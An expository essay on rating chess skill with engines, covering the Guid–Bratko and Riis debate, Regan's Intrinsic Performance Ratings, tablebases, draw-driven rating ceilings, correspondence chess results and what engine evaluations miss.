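Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used an engine to compare champions who had never met. They modified the engine Crafty to search 12 plies in every position and applied it to the title matches of all 14 classical world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. For each move, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of the move played from its evaluation of the best move. A player's score was the average of these differences, in pawns.

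José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss in the study, which covered more than 37,000 positions. Kramnik had the lowest average loss in a single match, at 0.0903 pawns a move against Kasparov in 2000. But Capablanca's positions were unusually simple, and players make fewer errors in simple positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how each player would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

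Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than some of the players it was used to judge. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Riis (2006) pointed out that this version of Crafty would by definition give its own moves a perfect score. Stronger engines would choose different moves more often, so Crafty would tend to rank engines above its own level in reverse order. In one of Riis's examples from human games, Crafty scored a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns, and did not include it among its top 20 moves.

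Guid and Bratko replied with a calculation. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the judge finds it with probability q, and each position has n inferior moves that are equally likely as mistakes. The judge credits the player whenever the two choose the same move, whether it is right or wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the share of moves credited is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

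If a judge identifies the best move 70 per cent of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, players who find 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the best moves get credit for 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent. These figures are all too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as strong as the judge gets no special advantage.

The reply assumes that the players' mistakes are independent of the judge's. Suppose the weakest of the three players makes the same mistake as the judge in 15 per cent of positions and errs in another 15 per cent where the judge is right. This player still finds 70 per cent of the best moves, but now also gets credit for 70 per cent and comes first. A perfect player would get 70 per cent too, while a copy of the judge would get 100. Riis was therefore right about players who resemble the judge, and Guid and Bratko were right about players whose errors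 are unrelated to the judge's.

Repeating the analysis with other engines can help show which case describes the champions. Guid and Bratko did this in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Capablanca stayed ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, with every program and at every search depth. But Rybka 3 put Kasparov above Karpov, where Crafty had the opposite order, and it rated Bobby Fischer considerably higher than Crafty had. The choice of program therefore affected small differences between players but not large ones.

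Agreement among engines isn't conclusive, because they may share a preference for quiet play. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that a player who steers the game into difficult positions to improve the chances of winning is likely to have a worse average loss than a quiet player. A more demanding test checks whether judgements of moves predict results. Koppe (2017), in *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?*, reports that the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot had Stockfish evaluate over two million positions from the games of 20 champions. Alliot estimated how often each champion made errors of different sizes in different situations, then simulated matches between them. For champions who had actually played each other, the simulations predicted the scores better than Elo ratings did. Magnus Carlsen was the favourite against all the others.

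### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

Regan's Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) expresses the quality of a player's moves as a number on the Elo scale. In the version he applied to computer matches, the engine Rybka 3 first evaluates nearly every legal move in each position to a reported depth of 13. He leaves out the first eight turns, repeated sequences and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

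A model then turns these evaluations into the probability that the player will choose each move. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, describe a player with two numbers, a sensitivity s and a consistency c. If δ is the amount by which a move is worse than the best one, scaled down when one side already has an advantage, the model calculates

u = exp(−(δ / s)^c)

and makes the move's probability equal to the best move's probability raised to the power 1/u. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1.

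Suppose a position has three moves, with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 pawns, and a player has s = 0.1 and c = 0.5. The model gives these moves probabilities of 65, 31 and 4 per cent. For a player with s = 0.05, who notices smaller differences, the probabilities are 73, 27 and about 0.5 per cent. A higher c mainly makes large errors rarer.

Lecture notes from Regan's course, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+*, set out the remaining steps:

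1. Find the values of s and c that best fit the player's actual moves. These define a virtual player.
2. Calculate the average error that this virtual player would make in a fixed reference set of 150 games.
3. Convert the average error into a rating, using a formula that Regan fitted to thousands of games by players of known rating, from 1600 to 2700.

Players' actual average errors depend partly on how difficult their games were, which is the problem raised by Capablanca's simple positions. Regan therefore compares everyone's virtual player on the same reference set of positions.

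The table gives some of Regan's results for matches that earlier sections rated by score. The margins are two standard deviations.

| Year | Engine | Engine's IPR | Human opposition | Opposition's IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2120 ± 490 | David Levy | 2280 ± 415 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2850 ± 190 | Garry Kasparov | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | 3055 ± 140 | Vladimir Kramnik | 2885 ± 155 |
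| 2005 | Hydra | 3160 ± 115 | Michael Adams | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz | 2905 ± 165 | Mercosur field | 2250 ± 265 |

An IPR can be calculated even when one side wins every game. Hydra drew one of its six games against Adams, and without that draw, the score alone would have given an infinite estimate of its rating lead. Its IPR is based on 210 of its moves instead. But a few games are still a small sample, and HiTech's IPR varied widely in 1989. It was 3085 in a four-game match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker and 2445 in that year's World Computer Chess Championship.

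Regan warns that the IPR measures accuracy more than the problems a player sets the opponent, and that it "is really measuring similarity to Rybka 3". He thinks the scale probably loses resolution before 3100. Above that level, an engine that disagrees with Rybka may have found a better move, but the model counts that move as an error. Jonny won the 2015 computer championship with 7 points from 8 games and an IPR of 2970, while the next four programs had a combined IPR of 3035. In 2013 Junior also finished first with a lower IPR than the four programs behind it. Both differences are within the margins of error, but a measure that could separate engines at this level should not often rate the winner below its rivals.

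A stronger judge would raise the limit but not remove it, because any new judge must still be calibrated on players of known rating. Regan's scale was fitted to human players rated no higher than 2700, so its ratings for superhuman engines are extrapolations.

Nor do the margins cover the choice of judge. They also leave out how erratically someone played. A player who alternates blunders with brilliant moves can have the same s and c, and so the same IPR and margin, as a steady player in the same positions. The notes therefore treat the margins as confidence in the measurement only, and suggest repeatedly resampling a player's moves to capture the rest. They also give results for the 2024 Candidates tournaments, using several judges:

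| Judging engine | Open section | Women's section |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | 2730 ± 55 | 2630 ± 60 |
| Komodo 13.3 | 2700 ± 55 | 2620 ± 65 |
| Komodo 10 | 2695 ± 70 | 2610 ± 65 |
| Stockfish 7 | 2690 ± 50 | 2630 ± 55 |

For human players, the four judges agree well with one another. They agree less well with FIDE's ratings, which averaged 2745 in the open section and 2517 in the women's, a gap of 228 points. The average IPRs, including those from a second way of weighting the moves, were 2699 and 2623, a gap of 76 points. Either the FIDE ratings exaggerated the difference between the two groups, or the players in the open section were better in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

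### The judge that cannot err

A tablebase has none of these problems for the positions it covers, because it contains their true results. Programmers build one by starting from checkmates and working backwards through every position that can lead to them. The Lomonosov tables, computed in Moscow, cover all positions with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes. The longest forced mate in them lasts 545 moves.

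In 1978 Ken Thompson used an early table to test the grandmaster Walter Browne in the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins, and players had assumed that the defender must keep the rook close to the king. Thompson's table showed that the rook could often move away safely and that the defender could hold out for up to 31 moves. Browne had 50 moves to capture the rook before the defender could claim a draw. He failed at his first attempt against the table's perfect defence. After extensive study he tried again and captured the rook on move 50, at least 19 moves later than necessary.

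In 2006, Riis distinguished moves that only delay a win, which are harmless in theory, from moves that turn a win into a draw, which are serious mistakes. Browne's small delays became serious once they had used up the 50 moves. A tablebase can identify both kinds of error exactly. In 2003, Guy Haworth, Regan's co-author, proposed using tablebases to benchmark humans and engines that have no access to them.

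Engines' evaluations can differ greatly from these true results. Regan describes a seven-piece position that the Lomonosov tables show to be a draw, but engines typically give White an advantage of one to two pawns. In one line, White seems to come out a bishop and a knight ahead, which an engine may value at six or seven pawns. Black's king then makes a quiet move that attacks both pieces and wins one of them back, which draws the game. White can delay that king move with a series of checks until it lies beyond the depth of the search. Evaluations of nearby positions can vary with the engine, the search depth, and even the amount of memory.

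But a wrong evaluation doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong move. A participant in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* reported that giving Stockfish the seven-piece tables adds fewer than five rating points, even from unbalanced openings. If so, recent versions either play these endings almost perfectly without help or rarely reach one where the tables would change the result. In Go, KataGo got some of the solved endgames in the University of Alberta thesis wrong, so strong engines don't always play perfectly even in positions small enough to solve exactly.

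With a complete tablebase for chess, we could count an engine's errors but not measure how good it is at provoking errors by its opponents. As Riis argued, all moves that keep a drawn position drawn are equally good against perfect play. Some of them make a mistake by the opponent much more likely, but how much more depends on the opponent.

### A ceiling on ratings

Guaranteed draws probably explain why the self-play ratings of recent Stockfish versions levelled off near 3600, and they may limit chess ratings more generally. If the starting position is a draw, as nearly everyone believes, a very strong engine may be able to draw at least a fraction d of its games against any opponent. The table shows the highest score an opponent could then get against it, and the largest rating lead that score allows.

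| Games the engine can always draw | Opponent's best possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

Regan used this argument to suggest that chess ratings may have a hard ceiling not far above today's engines. If an engine rated 3600 can draw nine tenths of its games against any opponent, a perfect player that met only this engine could not earn a rating above 3635.

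The conclusion requires d to hold against any opponent. A high draw rate against ordinary opponents doesn't establish that, because somebody might build an opponent that exploits a hidden weakness, as researchers did with KataGo. Regan notes that the engine might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random, because an opponent could prepare a win against fixed replies. The value of d also depends on the playing conditions, since an engine that always draws from the normal starting position may lose often from an unbalanced opening or with less time.

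The ceiling also limits the rating scale more than it limits skill. A perfect player might beat opponents that make occasional mistakes far more often than today's engines do, which could raise its rating on a list with many participants. Regan expected the ceiling in Go to be higher, because the games are longer and a tiny difference decides who wins. With a komi of 7.5 points, a game of Go normally can't end in a draw.

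### Correspondence chess

The best evidence about draws between very strong players comes from correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, databases and tablebases, and typically gives them 50 days for every ten moves. Each game is therefore close to a contest between two engines with days to analyse each move and a human on each side choosing what to analyse.

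Winning at correspondence chess has become harder. The champion won six of 16 games in the world championship final that began in 2009 (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*), but three wins were enough in the final that began in 2015 (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), the 32nd champion, reports that he won only two more games than he lost, and that one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so his opponent could have claimed a draw.

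None of the 136 games in the 33rd final was won by play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins awarded after the death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, and by August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished, all as draws, according to Tani (2026) in the next report of the same title.

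The two finals together produced about 180 draws and no games won by play. If each game had a 2 per cent chance of a decisive result, a run like this would happen about once in 40 tries. So d may well be above 98 per cent when these players face each other, which would cap the measurable lead at about seven points. The finals included no perfect player, so the results can't show that these players are unbeatable. The same results could also occur if every finalist relied on similar engines with the same blind spots.

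Ratings can hardly move when nearly every game is a draw. In 2021 the ICCF commissioned a new system from the Harvard statistician Mark Glickman, as the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports. Glickman analysed 149,731 games between players rated exactly 50 points apart and found that draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, he therefore lets the draw rate depend on strength. Leaving aside the first-move advantage, if two players both have strength θ, a draw is

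exp(β₀ + β₁ × θ)

times as likely as a win for either one of them, where β₀ and β₁ are estimated from past games. When β₁ is positive, a draw between equals slightly raises the estimated strength of both, because strong players draw more often. But this gain shrinks towards zero as draws become certain. The ICCF adopted the system in 2023. It describes the draws more accurately, but it can't separate finalists who all draw with one another.

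Another proposal is to look at how each game was drawn. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a 78-game test of a tiebreak devised by Venceslav Rutar. A win counts 5–0, a draw with a material advantage 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. This separates players' scores, but it also changes what they play for. In a drawn position, a player who wants the 3–1 score should keep an extra pawn, even if giving it up would make the opponent more likely to make a mistake.

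### What an engine's verdict leaves out

When people play a position that an engine evaluates as equal, one side can still have easier moves. Park (2026) tested this in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* with 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. These positions occurred about 16 million times in Park's sample of Lichess games from October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's actual score with the score that the players' ratings predicted.

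The typical difference was small, about 1.8 percentage points, which corresponds to a rating lead of 13 points. Chance alone would produce some differences, so Park divided the accounts into two separate groups and measured each position in both. Positions that favoured White in one group tended to favour White in the other. After allowing for the general tendencies of each opening, an average of 69 per cent of a position's difference carried over. Measurement error could explain the rest. The pattern reappeared in games from June 2026. In 71 positions, the difference was at least five percentage points in the same direction in both groups.

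Thinking times also suggest that one side had harder decisions. In those 71 positions, the side that scored worse than expected took an average of 4.2 seconds over its move, and the other side took 2.5. But players choose their openings, and those who reach a position regularly may know it better than others with the same rating. Park acknowledges that only an experiment assigning players to positions at random could distinguish between the two explanations.

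The same advantage is also worth more to stronger players, as Regan found by comparing Stockfish 7's evaluations with the results of human games. Players rated around 1600 needed an evaluation roughly 1.6 times as large as players in the 2600s did to have the same expected score. A commentator who reports only the engine's evaluation may therefore mislead a club player about who is likely to win, even if the evaluation is accurate.

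People can also learn new ideas from engines, but not easily from a number alone. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that human players might not know. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and that a less trained version of the network could learn from examples.

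Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final test than in the first. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The scores also share the IPR's limitation because they measured agreement with AlphaZero. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have received no credit.
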